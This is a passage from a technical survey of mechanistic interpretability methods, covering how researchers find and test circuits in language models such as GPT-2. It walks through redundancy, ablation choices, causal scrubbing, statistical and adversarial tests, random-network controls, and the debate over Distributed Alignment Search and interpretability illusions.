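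A researcher can tell the three circuits apart by intervening inside the network. When X is 0, forcing A to 1 makes the full model output 1. The circuit {B} doesn't include A, so it still outputs 0 and fails the test. The circuit {A} fails when the researcher forces B to 1 instead, so only {A, B} matches the full model.

Someone designed that redundancy. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that language models have alternatives like these anyway, because a model's output is a sum of many small contributions and different selections can add up to nearly the same total. In their proof, the logits of circuit $C$ on prompt $x$ are, in slightly simplified form,

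$$z^C(x) = b(x) + \sum_{e \in C} J_e(x) + r_C(x),$$

where $J_e$ is the contribution of edge $e$, $b$ is a starting value common to all circuits, and $r_C$ is whatever the sum fails to capture. The published formula uses the full model's logits for $b$. That can't be quite right, because it would count every contribution twice for a circuit that keeps all the edges, but $b$ cancels when we compare two circuits.

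A small example shows why many circuits can have nearly the same total effect. Suppose 20 edges each add between 0 and 1 to the right answer's margin on some prompt. These edges form 184,756 possible ten-edge circuits, each adding a total between 0 and 10. If we divide that range into 100 bins of width 0.1, some bin must contain at least 1,848 circuits, whose margins differ by no more than 0.1. Two circuits in the same bin may still share nine of their ten edges, so Chen and colleagues also require the bin to hold more circuits than can overlap heavily with any one of them. At least two circuits in the bin must then have low overlap.

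The remaining difference between the two circuits doesn't affect accuracy, which depends only on which token has the highest logit. If the top token leads the next by $\gamma$, changing every logit by less than $\gamma/2$ can't change the answer. With a lead of 4, for example, every logit can shift by 1.9 in either direction and the top token stays the same.

Their main result, Theorem A.4, combines these steps. Under the theorem, two circuits with low overlap both keep the full model's accuracy if their total contributions nearly match on every prompt and their logits stay close enough to the full model's. The theorem assumes that such a pair exists. Separate lemmas are meant to show this by counting bins, but the guarantee weakens quickly as prompts are added. In the example with 20 edges, two prompts make 10,000 bins, so at least one bin must hold 19 or more circuits. Three prompts make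 a million bins, which is more than the number of circuits, so the count no longer guarantees that any two circuits match.

Chen and colleagues write that the number of bins grows only polynomially with the number of recorded values, but in their formula it grows exponentially. Their proof also uses a coarser graph, in which GPT-2 small has only 156 edges, one for each head and MLP layer. Even with two bins per value, the guarantee stops holding at about 150 recorded values. A researcher who records one number per prompt reaches that limit at about 150 prompts. One who records a logit for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary exceeds it with a single prompt.

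Two circuits in the same bin agree with each other, but both could still be unfaithful to the full model. Their closeness to the model is a separate assumption, so this argument has the same gap as the simple count of subgraphs.

The hardest assumption to accept is local linearity, which requires each edge to contribute about the same amount whichever other edges are present. This is reasonable for small changes to the model, but a sparse circuit leaves out nearly all the edges. The circuits that Chen and colleagues found for the IOI task keep only about 3% of them. GPT-2's backup name movers are a known exception to the assumption because they contribute more when the main name movers are removed.

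The proof also leaves out normalization, the step in which the model rescales the residual stream to a roughly standard size before passing it to a component. Suppose two components add vectors of length 3 and 4 at right angles. The sum has length 5, so after rescaling to length 1 the contributions are 0.6 and 0.8. If we remove the second component, the first one's contribution rises from 0.6 to 1, although the first component hasn't changed.

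Chen and colleagues describe a plausible way for rival circuits to arise, but they don't prove that a trained model contains any. Their experiments, in which they search for such circuits directly, are better evidence.

### Too few inputs or too many pathways

Circuits that match by coincidence on two prompts will probably differ on a third, so a match of that kind isn't redundancy. Redundant circuits match on every input that the task allows. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a toy network small enough to check this completely. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six parts:

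$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network outputs the XOR of all six parts. Identical parts cancel in pairs, so the output is always $x_2$. The circuit $\{v_1\}$ also outputs $x_2$, and so does $\{v_2, v_4\}$, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. These two circuits share no parts, yet both match the network on all four possible inputs. Of the 64 subsets of parts, 16 match the network on every input.

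If the ambiguity comes from too few inputs, researchers can reduce it by finding inputs that vary in new ways. But ambiguity caused by redundancy in the network remains even after they have tested every input, so they have to add a criterion, intervene inside the network, or accept several sufficient circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit singles out $\{v_1\}$ in the six-part network, but it doesn't single out a circuit in the network with A and B.

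It is hard to tell which kind of ambiguity is present in a language model because nobody can test every prompt. If two circuits agree on many varied prompts, that is evidence of redundancy but not proof. Whether two circuits are redundant also depends on which inputs belong to the task. In the invented "apple" example, the context pathway and the capital-letter pathway are redundant if the task includes only sentences about the company that capitalize "Apple", but not if it also includes "Apple pie".

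### The cost of searching

Even with ideal inputs, a researcher may not be able to find the smallest circuit or count the others that fit. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this for multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of layers of neurons. One problem they studied is how to find a circuit within a given size limit that produces the same output as the network on a single input when everything else is removed. They prove that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed circuit, but no known method finds one in reasonable time for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

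Requiring the circuit to match on all inputs makes the problem even harder. It becomes complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Even checking a proposed circuit can take far too long, because the number of possible inputs doubles with each added binary input. Counting the circuits that match, on one input or on all of them, is also intractable, so there is no practical way in general to find out how many other circuits match too. The problem remains hard even if the search is limited to shallow networks or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size.

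Adolfi and colleagues give a fast method for an easier problem, finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit for a given input. This is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. The rest of the circuit may contain any number of unnecessary neurons. They suggest that ACDC, a widely used search program, is well suited to finding this kind of circuit. ACDC goes through a model's edges one at a time and removes an edge if doing so has little effect.

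In the six-part network, such a search can remove $v_6$, which is always 0, but removing any one of the other five parts changes the output. The search therefore stops with five parts, even though $v_1$ alone would be enough. To go further, it would have to remove two identical parts together, and checking all pairs, triples and larger groups quickly becomes impractical as the network grows.

These proofs are about the worst case, so circuits in a particular trained network could be easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. Their results apply to circuits whose units are individual neurons, and therefore to neuron-by-neuron searches in a transformer's MLP layers. They apply less directly to searches that treat whole attention heads and MLP layers as units.

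## How do researchers test a candidate circuit?

Researchers can't compare every possible circuit in a language model, so they usually take one candidate and look for evidence against it. The easiest test to pass is whether the circuit can do the task by itself. In stricter tests, researchers check whether damage affects the circuit and the full model in the same way, whether each part computes what they think it does, and how badly the circuit fails on the prompts it handles worst.

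### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by three criteria, all based on the average logit difference

$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[f(C(X); X)\big].$$

Here $X$ is a prompt, $C(X)$ is the output of circuit $C$ with the rest of the model mean-ablated, and $f$ is the logit difference on that prompt.

A circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, where $M$ is the full model. A small difference shows that the circuit is sufficient on average under this ablation, but the model may also use parts that the circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues added completeness to detect such parts. A circuit is complete if

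$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every set $K$ of the circuit's own parts. In other words, removing the same parts from the circuit and from the model should leave the two performing about equally well.

Suppose the side-by-side model, with circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$, has a logit difference of 4 if either circuit works and 0 if neither does. $C_1$ is perfectly faithful, because $F(C_1) = F(M) = 4$. But if $K$ is all of $C_1$, removing $K$ leaves nothing in the circuit, which scores 0, while the model still has $C_2$ and scores 4, so $C_1$ is incomplete.

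Minimality guards against useless parts. For every part $v$ of the circuit, there must be some set $K$ of other parts for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The criterion includes $K$ because of redundancy. In the circuit that combines $C_1$ and $C_2$, removing one part of $C_1$ changes nothing as long as $C_2$ is intact. If we first remove $C_2$, losing that part takes the logit difference from 4 to 0, so the part belongs in the circuit.

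The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small completeness gaps. But when they built $K$ by adding parts one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference, so the circuit isn't strictly complete. The 13-head baseline, which was more faithful than the full circuit, did clearly worse on random subsets and classes, and about equally badly under the targeted search. Testing completeness can therefore distinguish circuits that testing faithfulness can't, but neither of these circuits is strictly complete.

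Every head passed the minimality test, scoring at least 1% of the model's logit difference. The test is lenient because the researcher can choose a different $K$ for each head and needs only one that works.

### Noising and denoising

Researchers often build a candidate circuit by patching one component at a time, and the direction of the patching affects which components they find. Suppose again that a component C receives the answer from A and B. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the components found by patching in each direction when C needs both inputs (AND) and when either is enough (OR).

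| Arrangement | Noising one part at a time finds | Denoising one part at a time finds |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | A, B and C | C only |
| C = A OR B | C only | A, B and C |

Researchers will therefore miss many of a model's parallel pathways if they noise it, and most of the steps in a long dependent chain if they denoise it.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring it also restores everything the earlier parts contributed to it. So when denoising one late component restores the answer, that component may have done only the last step.

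One recommended way to confirm a finished circuit is to noise everything outside it at once, using prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to track. This is the faithfulness test with activations resampled from other prompts instead of averaged. If the circuit passes, it carries enough information to produce the answer, but the researcher could still be wrong about what each part does with that information.

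### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test claims about what each part of a circuit computes. Suppose a model receives three numbers and outputs "true" if the first or the second is above 3. A researcher thinks that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the results, and C is irrelevant. If the researcher is right, A's activation can be replaced with its activation on any other input whose first number is on the same side of 3, without changing the model's output.

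The procedure makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run:

1. Write the model as a graph, write the hypothesis as a smaller graph, and state which component plays the role of each step.
2. Pick a reference input, say (5, 6, 7). D should be "true" here.
3. Starting from the output, pick another input on which D should also be "true", say (8, 0, 4).
4. For each component that feeds D, pick a further input that matches (8, 0, 4) on that component's supposed result. A could use (9, 2, 1), because 9 is above 3, and B could use (2, 1, 6), because 1 is not.
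5. For components that supposedly don't matter, such as C, use any input at all.
6. Continue back to the inputs in the same way, compute the output from this mixture, and repeat for many reference inputs.

If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before. This test is stricter than a faithfulness test because it also scrambles the activations inside the circuit, keeping only what should matter under the hypothesis.

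Redwood Research tested hypotheses about a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. It used causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable and measures how much performance is recovered. A detailed hypothesis about how two heads count the brackets recovered 88% of performance, one about how a third head checks the nesting recovered 84%, and the two combined recovered 72%. More detailed hypotheses tend to score lower because they allow more replacements. For induction, where a model predicts that a token will follow the same token it followed earlier in the text, the textbook account recovered only 35%. The team raised this to 86%, largely by revising the hypothesis to let information through additional paths. Some of the improvement therefore came from making a weaker claim.

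A wrong hypothesis can still pass, for example when two properties always occur together in the prompts, because the procedure can't show which one a component detects. On a dataset where every capitalized "Apple" refers to the company, a component that detects capital letters would pass as one that detects companies.

Omissions can also cancel out. A model's margin of 10 might come from helpful components that add 12 and opposing components that subtract 2. A hypothesis that includes only helpful components adding 10 would get a perfect score, even though it misses a helpful component and all the opposing ones. Redwood Research gives the IOI circuit's negative name movers as a real example of opposing components.

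The replacements can even help the model by removing noise. For two activations $u$ and $v$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(u + v) = \mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Var}(v) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(u, v).$$

If $u$ and $v$ tend to rise and fall together, taking them from different inputs removes the last term and the variation it contributes. If that variation was hurting the model, the hypothesis scores better for a reason unrelated to its accuracy. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most, which would expose many of these errors.

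Few researchers have taken up the method. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on it, wrote in a later review that it is somewhat annoying to implement and that it makes explanations look bad, which he thinks is because they are bad. The team got mediocre results on IOI and stopped doing interpretability research a few months later. A reply to his review listed successes on toy models, including networks trained on modular arithmetic.

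### How the measurement changes the score

The 87% faithfulness of the IOI circuit depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Miller and colleagues list six choices involved in any such measurement: the size of the units, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to damage a normal run or repair an altered one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They found that no two of seven earlier studies had made the same choices. They then remeasured the IOI circuit, changing one thing at a time.

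| Change to the measurement | Effect on the IOI circuit's faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using averages | Lower, clearly so only when ablating heads |
| Ignore the token positions specified for each head | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the averages | Higher |
| Test only prompts where the answer is the second name | Higher than where it is the first |
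| Compute a percentage per prompt, then average | Much higher |

The last change can make a large difference to the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 500%, gives 288%.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and token positions, so ablating edges at those positions should be the test that best matches their hypothesis. In that test, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A good average can therefore come from large errors in both directions.

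Miller and colleagues found the same sensitivity in the docstring circuit, which Heimersheim and Janiak had identified in a four-layer transformer without MLPs. The model reads a Python function and a partly written description of its parameters, and predicts the next parameter's name. Heimersheim and Janiak had tested the circuit by resampling whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit scored much higher with averaging than with resampling, so Heimersheim and Janiak could have become more or less confident in it depending on which method they used. The circuit scored low when it was restricted to the token positions they had specified, which suggests that important computation happens elsewhere in the prompt.

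Even when every activation in a model is replaced, its score depends on the replacement method. In a third task, Pythia-2.8B has to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing every activation with its average reduces accuracy to about a third, the level of chance. If the replacements instead come from a prompt about a player of another sport, the model is wrong every time.

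Researchers can resolve some of these disagreements by stating exactly what they are claiming. If they claim that a circuit is made of edges, for example, they should test it by ablating edges. The choice of replacement value is harder to settle because it partly determines what task the circuit has to do, as the earlier example of predicting a name showed. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit unless researchers also specify the ablation and the measure.

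Later work supports these findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites experiments from 2025 in which circuits changed with minor experimental choices. Rai and colleagues tested four automatically discovered GPT-2 circuits on prompts with the names in each order. All four scored higher when the answer was the second name, by 0.32 to 0.45 on a scale where the full model scores 1. None of the four was very faithful, so this is modest support, but it shows that the effect isn't limited to Wang's 26 heads. The effect may occur because GPT-2 uses partly different signals for the two orders, as Franco and colleagues found.

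### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned similar criteria into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). Each test starts from the assumption that the circuit is ideal, and the circuit fails if the data give strong enough evidence against that assumption.

To test equivalence, researchers compare the circuit's score with the model's on each prompt. If the two are equally good, each should win about half the time, and the circuit fails if its share of wins is clearly outside the range from 40% to 60%. To test independence, they remove the circuit and check whether the remaining network's scores are still statistically related to the full model's. To test minimality, they remove each of the circuit's edges in turn and compare the effect with that of removing edges from random paths they have added to the circuit,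 which they presume to be useless. An edge counts as necessary if removing it has a larger effect than removing at least 90% of the added edges.

They applied the tests to two circuits planted in Tracr models and four that researchers had found by hand. Of those four, the induction and docstring circuits come from small transformers, and the other two come from GPT-2 small. One of the GPT-2 small circuits performs the greater-than task, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

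| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr: proportion of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr: reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The planted circuits show that a circuit can pass all three tests. But a failure on equivalence could be minor, because the test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the rest passes. Passing a test that uses too little data is weak evidence, because such a test will rarely find a fault. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss faults.

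The IOI circuit failed this minimality test even though every head passed Wang's version. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its edges with little effect, and about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit. Wang tests heads and Shi tests edges, but the tests also treat redundancy differently. Shi and colleagues remove one edge while leaving the rest of the circuit intact, so a backup part can easily look useless. In Wang's test, the same part counts as necessary if removing it matters once the parts it backs up are gone. The circuit that combines $C_1$ and $C_2$ would pass Wang's test and fail Shi's.

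Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, which is an easier test. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's size. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits with 30% of its size. A random circuit that leaves out even a tenth of the model will often lack something essential. Beating it shows that the researchers chose their edges well, but another carefully chosen circuit might do equally well.

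Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from the rest of the model. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, removing the docstring circuit no longer did noticeably more damage than removing them. Oddly, for IOI and greater-than, resampling the entire model did less damage than resampling only the circuit, but this didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from removing it.

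### The worst prompts

Most of these tests average over many prompts, which can hide serious failures on a few. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the worst failures of the IOI, docstring and greater-than circuits. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 normal prompts with each of 1,000 altered ones, giving a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the normal prompt, took all other activations from the altered one, and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is 0 when they are identical.

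| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Even the IOI circuit's average divergence of 5.15 is poor. Assuming natural logarithms, we would get the same divergence if the model were certain of a token and the circuit gave it a probability of 0.6%. This test is harder than Wang's because it covers the whole vocabulary instead of two names, and because the altered prompts could mention a different object and place, whereas the original dataset changed only the names. The parts outside the circuit could therefore bring in information about the wrong object as well as the wrong people.

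Many of the worst IOI pairs involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they didn't identify those parts. In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same altered prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the normal prompt didn't contain it, so some component outside the circuit must be able to affect the answer.

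The greater-than circuit did better. Even in its ten worst cases, its top prediction matched the model's. These cases were the worst because the normal prompt had a late year such as 94, which allows few answers, while the altered one had 01, which allows nearly all of them. The circuit still failed all three of Shi's ideal tests. Half of its edges may be unnecessary, though that wouldn't make it less faithful.

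The search sampled prompts at random, so it may have missed worse ones. With 1,049 independent samples, a researcher can be 95% confident that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th. That limits how common bad failures can be, but the rarest ones could still be far more severe. The task's prompts were also narrow, with only eight possible objects. Rai and colleagues later compared task variants and found that most of their circuits failed to transfer in at least one direction, which suggests that this narrowness matters.

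### Why an important part can look unnecessary

When researchers remove a part to see whether it is necessary, they assume that losing an important part will hurt the model's performance. This assumption fails when other parts can do the same job. In GPT-2, for example, backup heads took over when the name mover heads were removed.

Wang and colleagues examined the eight backup heads in the undamaged model and found that they did not all behave alike. Four already acted much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one preferred the repeated name, and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. The researchers guessed that the model had learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

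In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers in language models and found that another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the whole explanation for this compensation. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely token, so removing an earlier component can change how much these layers lower it.

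Compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% from the Hydra work. If a component adds 3 to the right answer's margin and later components make up 70% of the loss, removing it lowers the margin by only 0.9. A search that keeps components with an effect of at least 1 would discard that component. In the invented "apple" example, each pathway contributes the same amount with or without the other, so removing one lowers the margin by the full 3.

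Researchers can partly avoid compensation by other heads by measuring a head's direct contribution. When Wang and colleagues used path patching from a head to the logits, the other heads kept their original activations, so they could not compensate. The name mover heads stood out clearly in that test. But this test doesn't measure a head's effects through other heads, so it can't replace tests of the whole circuit.

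Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the definition of causation used in these experiments. Researchers generally count a component as a cause if the output would have been different without it. When two components can each produce the output alone, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so neither counts as a cause. The remedy is to remove components together as well as separately, as in Wang's completeness test, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test.

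Mueller also points out that this kind of dependence isn't always transitive. Suppose component A raises the answer's margin by 2 through component B and lowers it by 2 directly. Removing A weakens B, and removing B lowers the margin, but removing A leaves the margin unchanged. A researcher who tests one link at a time would include A in the circuit, while one who looks only at the final output would leave it out, even though both measured correctly.

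### Controls

A high score means little without a baseline, and the most common one is a set of random components. Comparing a circuit with random components can show that its effect doesn't come from disturbing just any part of the network, but not whether the circuit is unique, because several different circuits can score higher than random components.

Researchers can control for the kind of damage they do to a model by resampling, which replaces activations with values from other inputs. Redwood Research argues that setting a component to zero tests whether the model can do without it, when the researcher usually wants to know whether it carries information about the current prompt. Resampling keeps the usual range of values and breaks only their connection to the prompt. Yavuz used it to discover that one group of neurons provided a constant signal and nothing specific to each question.

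Testing a circuit on held-out prompts shows whether it fits only the prompts used to find it. The test is weak if the new prompts come from the same template and stronger if they have a different structure. In one of Rai and colleagues' comparisons, which used a simpler search method than their main results, a GPT-2 circuit scored 0.07 on the two-person IOI prompts it was found on and −0.62 on prompts with three people. A circuit found on prompts with added filler scored 0.33 on the plain two-person prompts, much better than the 0.07 scored by the circuit found on them. This second comparison revealed a fault in the search that neither circuit's score on its own prompts could have shown.

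*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends another control, running the same analysis on a network that hasn't learned anything. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions because they hadn't corrected for the large number of comparisons. The paper reproduces the mistake with a version of BERT with random weights. Across 300 film reviews, several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance.

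A standard statistical correction should remove those correlations. The classifier is a more serious problem because even a network with random weights preserves some information about the words in a review. The classifier's accuracy can therefore be well above chance but no higher than it would be with a random network, so the right comparison is with a random network rather than with chance. When the paper made this comparison for such classifiers, some apparent discoveries disappeared and others shrank considerably. Researchers can also randomize a single block of the network or use a partly trained version, depending on which explanation they want to rule out. The paper describes Shi and colleagues' tests as the closest existing example of this approach in circuit research.

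The comparison is harder for a circuit like the IOI one. A randomly initialized GPT-2 has no consistent preference for "Mary" over "John", so a circuit has no behavior to reproduce, and a percentage of a logit difference near zero is meaningless. A partly trained model that can barely do the task might be a better control. Even then, two different circuits in the trained model could beat the control by the same amount. The paper calls this overdetermination and recommends addressing it with more targeted interventions inside the network.

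## Can a proposed algorithm pass its test when the model does not run it?

In the studies so far, researchers mostly located the important parts of a model first and then asked what those parts compute. They can also start with an algorithm that would solve the task and look for each of its steps inside the model, which Méloux and colleagues call "what-then-where". The usual standard for whether a network implements an algorithm is causal abstraction, which requires that changing a step of the algorithm and making the matching change inside the network always lead to the same output. These changes are often meant to alter the output in a way the algorithm predicts, whereas the replacements in causal scrubbing should leave it unchanged.

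### Swapping one step

Suppose a network takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs (a AND b) OR c. We propose that it first computes m = a AND b, stores it in some activation, and then computes m OR c. To test this, we run the network on a "base" input and a "source" input, and patch the activation that supposedly holds m from the source run into the base run. Patching used this way is called an interchange intervention.

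With (1, 1, 0) as the base and (0, 1, 1) as the source, the network outputs 1 on both, but m is 1 in the base and 0 in the source. Replacing only the base's m with the source's should therefore give 0 OR 0, which is 0. If the activation held the network's final output instead of m, the swap would copy a 1 and the output would stay at 1, so our proposal would fail.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the percentage of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. This example has 64 pairs of base and source inputs. All 64 match if the activation holds m and the network uses it as proposed, and 40 match if the activation holds the final answer instead. An activation that the network ignores gets more matches than that, 52 (81%), because most swaps of m shouldn't change the output. On the 12 pairs where the output should change, the ignored activation scores 0. Researchers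 usually summarize the test with this percentage, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out, so it matters which pairs they include.

### Learning what to swap

A network need not keep m in a neuron of its own. Suppose one neuron holds m + c and another holds m − c. Swapping either neuron would mix the two variables, but the neurons' sum is 2m and their difference is 2c. We can change m by itself if we replace the sum and keep the difference, which means swapping along the direction (1, 1). For a unit vector $v$, a base activation $h_b$ and a source activation $h_s$, the result of the swap is

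$$h = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v.$$

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns such directions automatically. DAS rotates the activation space, assigns one or more of the new axes to the variable, and performs many swaps along them. It then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that also learns how many axes to assign to the variable.

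The original experiments found perfect alignments on two simple tasks. In one task, the variable was whether one word's meaning entails another's, but its representation broke down into representations of the individual words. So even a perfect alignment did not establish what the network had represented.

### The subspace illusion

DAS is trained only to produce the right outputs, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it can do this through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Their argument fits in two dimensions. Suppose one layer of a model that reads "apple" contains these two directions:

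- The first is 1 in sentences about the company and −1 in sentences about the fruit, but no later part of the model reads it. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected.
- The second is 0 in every sentence. If something set it to another value, later parts would add four times that value to the margin for the company. They call such a direction dormant.

The model gets its actual reading from another pathway, which gives a margin of 2 for the company and −2 for the fruit. At the layer in question, a company sentence has the activation (1, 0) and a fruit sentence has (−1, 0). Swapping along the first direction has no effect because nothing reads it. Swapping along the second replaces 0 with 0. But if we copy from the company sentence into the fruit sentence along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, we get

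$$(-1, 0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0, 1).$$

The second number is now 1, so later parts add 4 to the fruit sentence's margin, which goes from −2 to 2. The reverse swap gives (0, −1) and changes the company sentence's margin from 2 to −2. The model's interpretation changes whenever the algorithm predicts it should, so IIA is 100%, even though the model never uses either direction to interpret "apple".

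Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP made no significant contribution. Its 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the name position among these neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then swapped activations between prompts that introduce the two names in opposite orders. This swap should make the model prefer the wrong name.

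| Part swapped | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, while swapping one direction inside it removed nearly half of that preference. The two-dimensional example is odd in the same way. Swapping both numbers turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0), which leaves the dormant direction at 0 and so doesn't change the output.

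Another possible explanation is that the MLP contains two directions that both carry the name position and normally cancel each other's effects. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because they expect to find such a pair in almost every MLP layer between two communicating components. They accept the residual direction as genuine, partly because it keeps most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed.

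### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which they helped to develop, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept Makelov et al.'s algebra but reject the word "illusion", arguing that the swaps reveal facts about how the network's representations are arranged.

Part of Wu and colleagues' case rests on a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' original paper. The network turns an input x into three numbers (x, 0, x), then adds twice the second number to the third, so the output is x. When x is 1 and the source input is 5, replacing the third number with its value from the source input gives an output of 5. Replacing the component along the diagonal of the first two numbers instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Makelov and colleagues treat the third number as the real pathway and the diagonal as the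 illusory one. To detect an illusion, they remove a direction's disconnected part and check whether the rest still works. Wu and colleagues applied this check to the third number and got an output of 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect, so the check would seem to reject the real pathway too.

This calculation is less damaging than it looks, because the entire loss comes from the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), being shorter than a unit vector. When Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, the output is 5. A footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the loss larger, which is wrong for this network. However, the diagonal also gives 5 after rescaling, because its remainder points the same way, so the check doesn't distinguish the two pathways here. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating its axes makes the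 diagonal take the role of the third number. In GPT-2, a rotation like that would have to mix activations from different components.

The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got an IIA of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and they regard 4% as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can fall by about half without changing the prediction, as it does when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often contribute to the same signal, so a component matters if intervening on it removes half of the model's preference for the right name, even if that alone doesn't flip the answer.

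Makelov and colleagues also reported the effect in factual recall, but there they learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction will probably fail on other facts, and that it tests only the uninteresting algorithm "return the source prompt's answer". This criticism seems right, and it weakens the evidence from factual recall more than the evidence from IOI.

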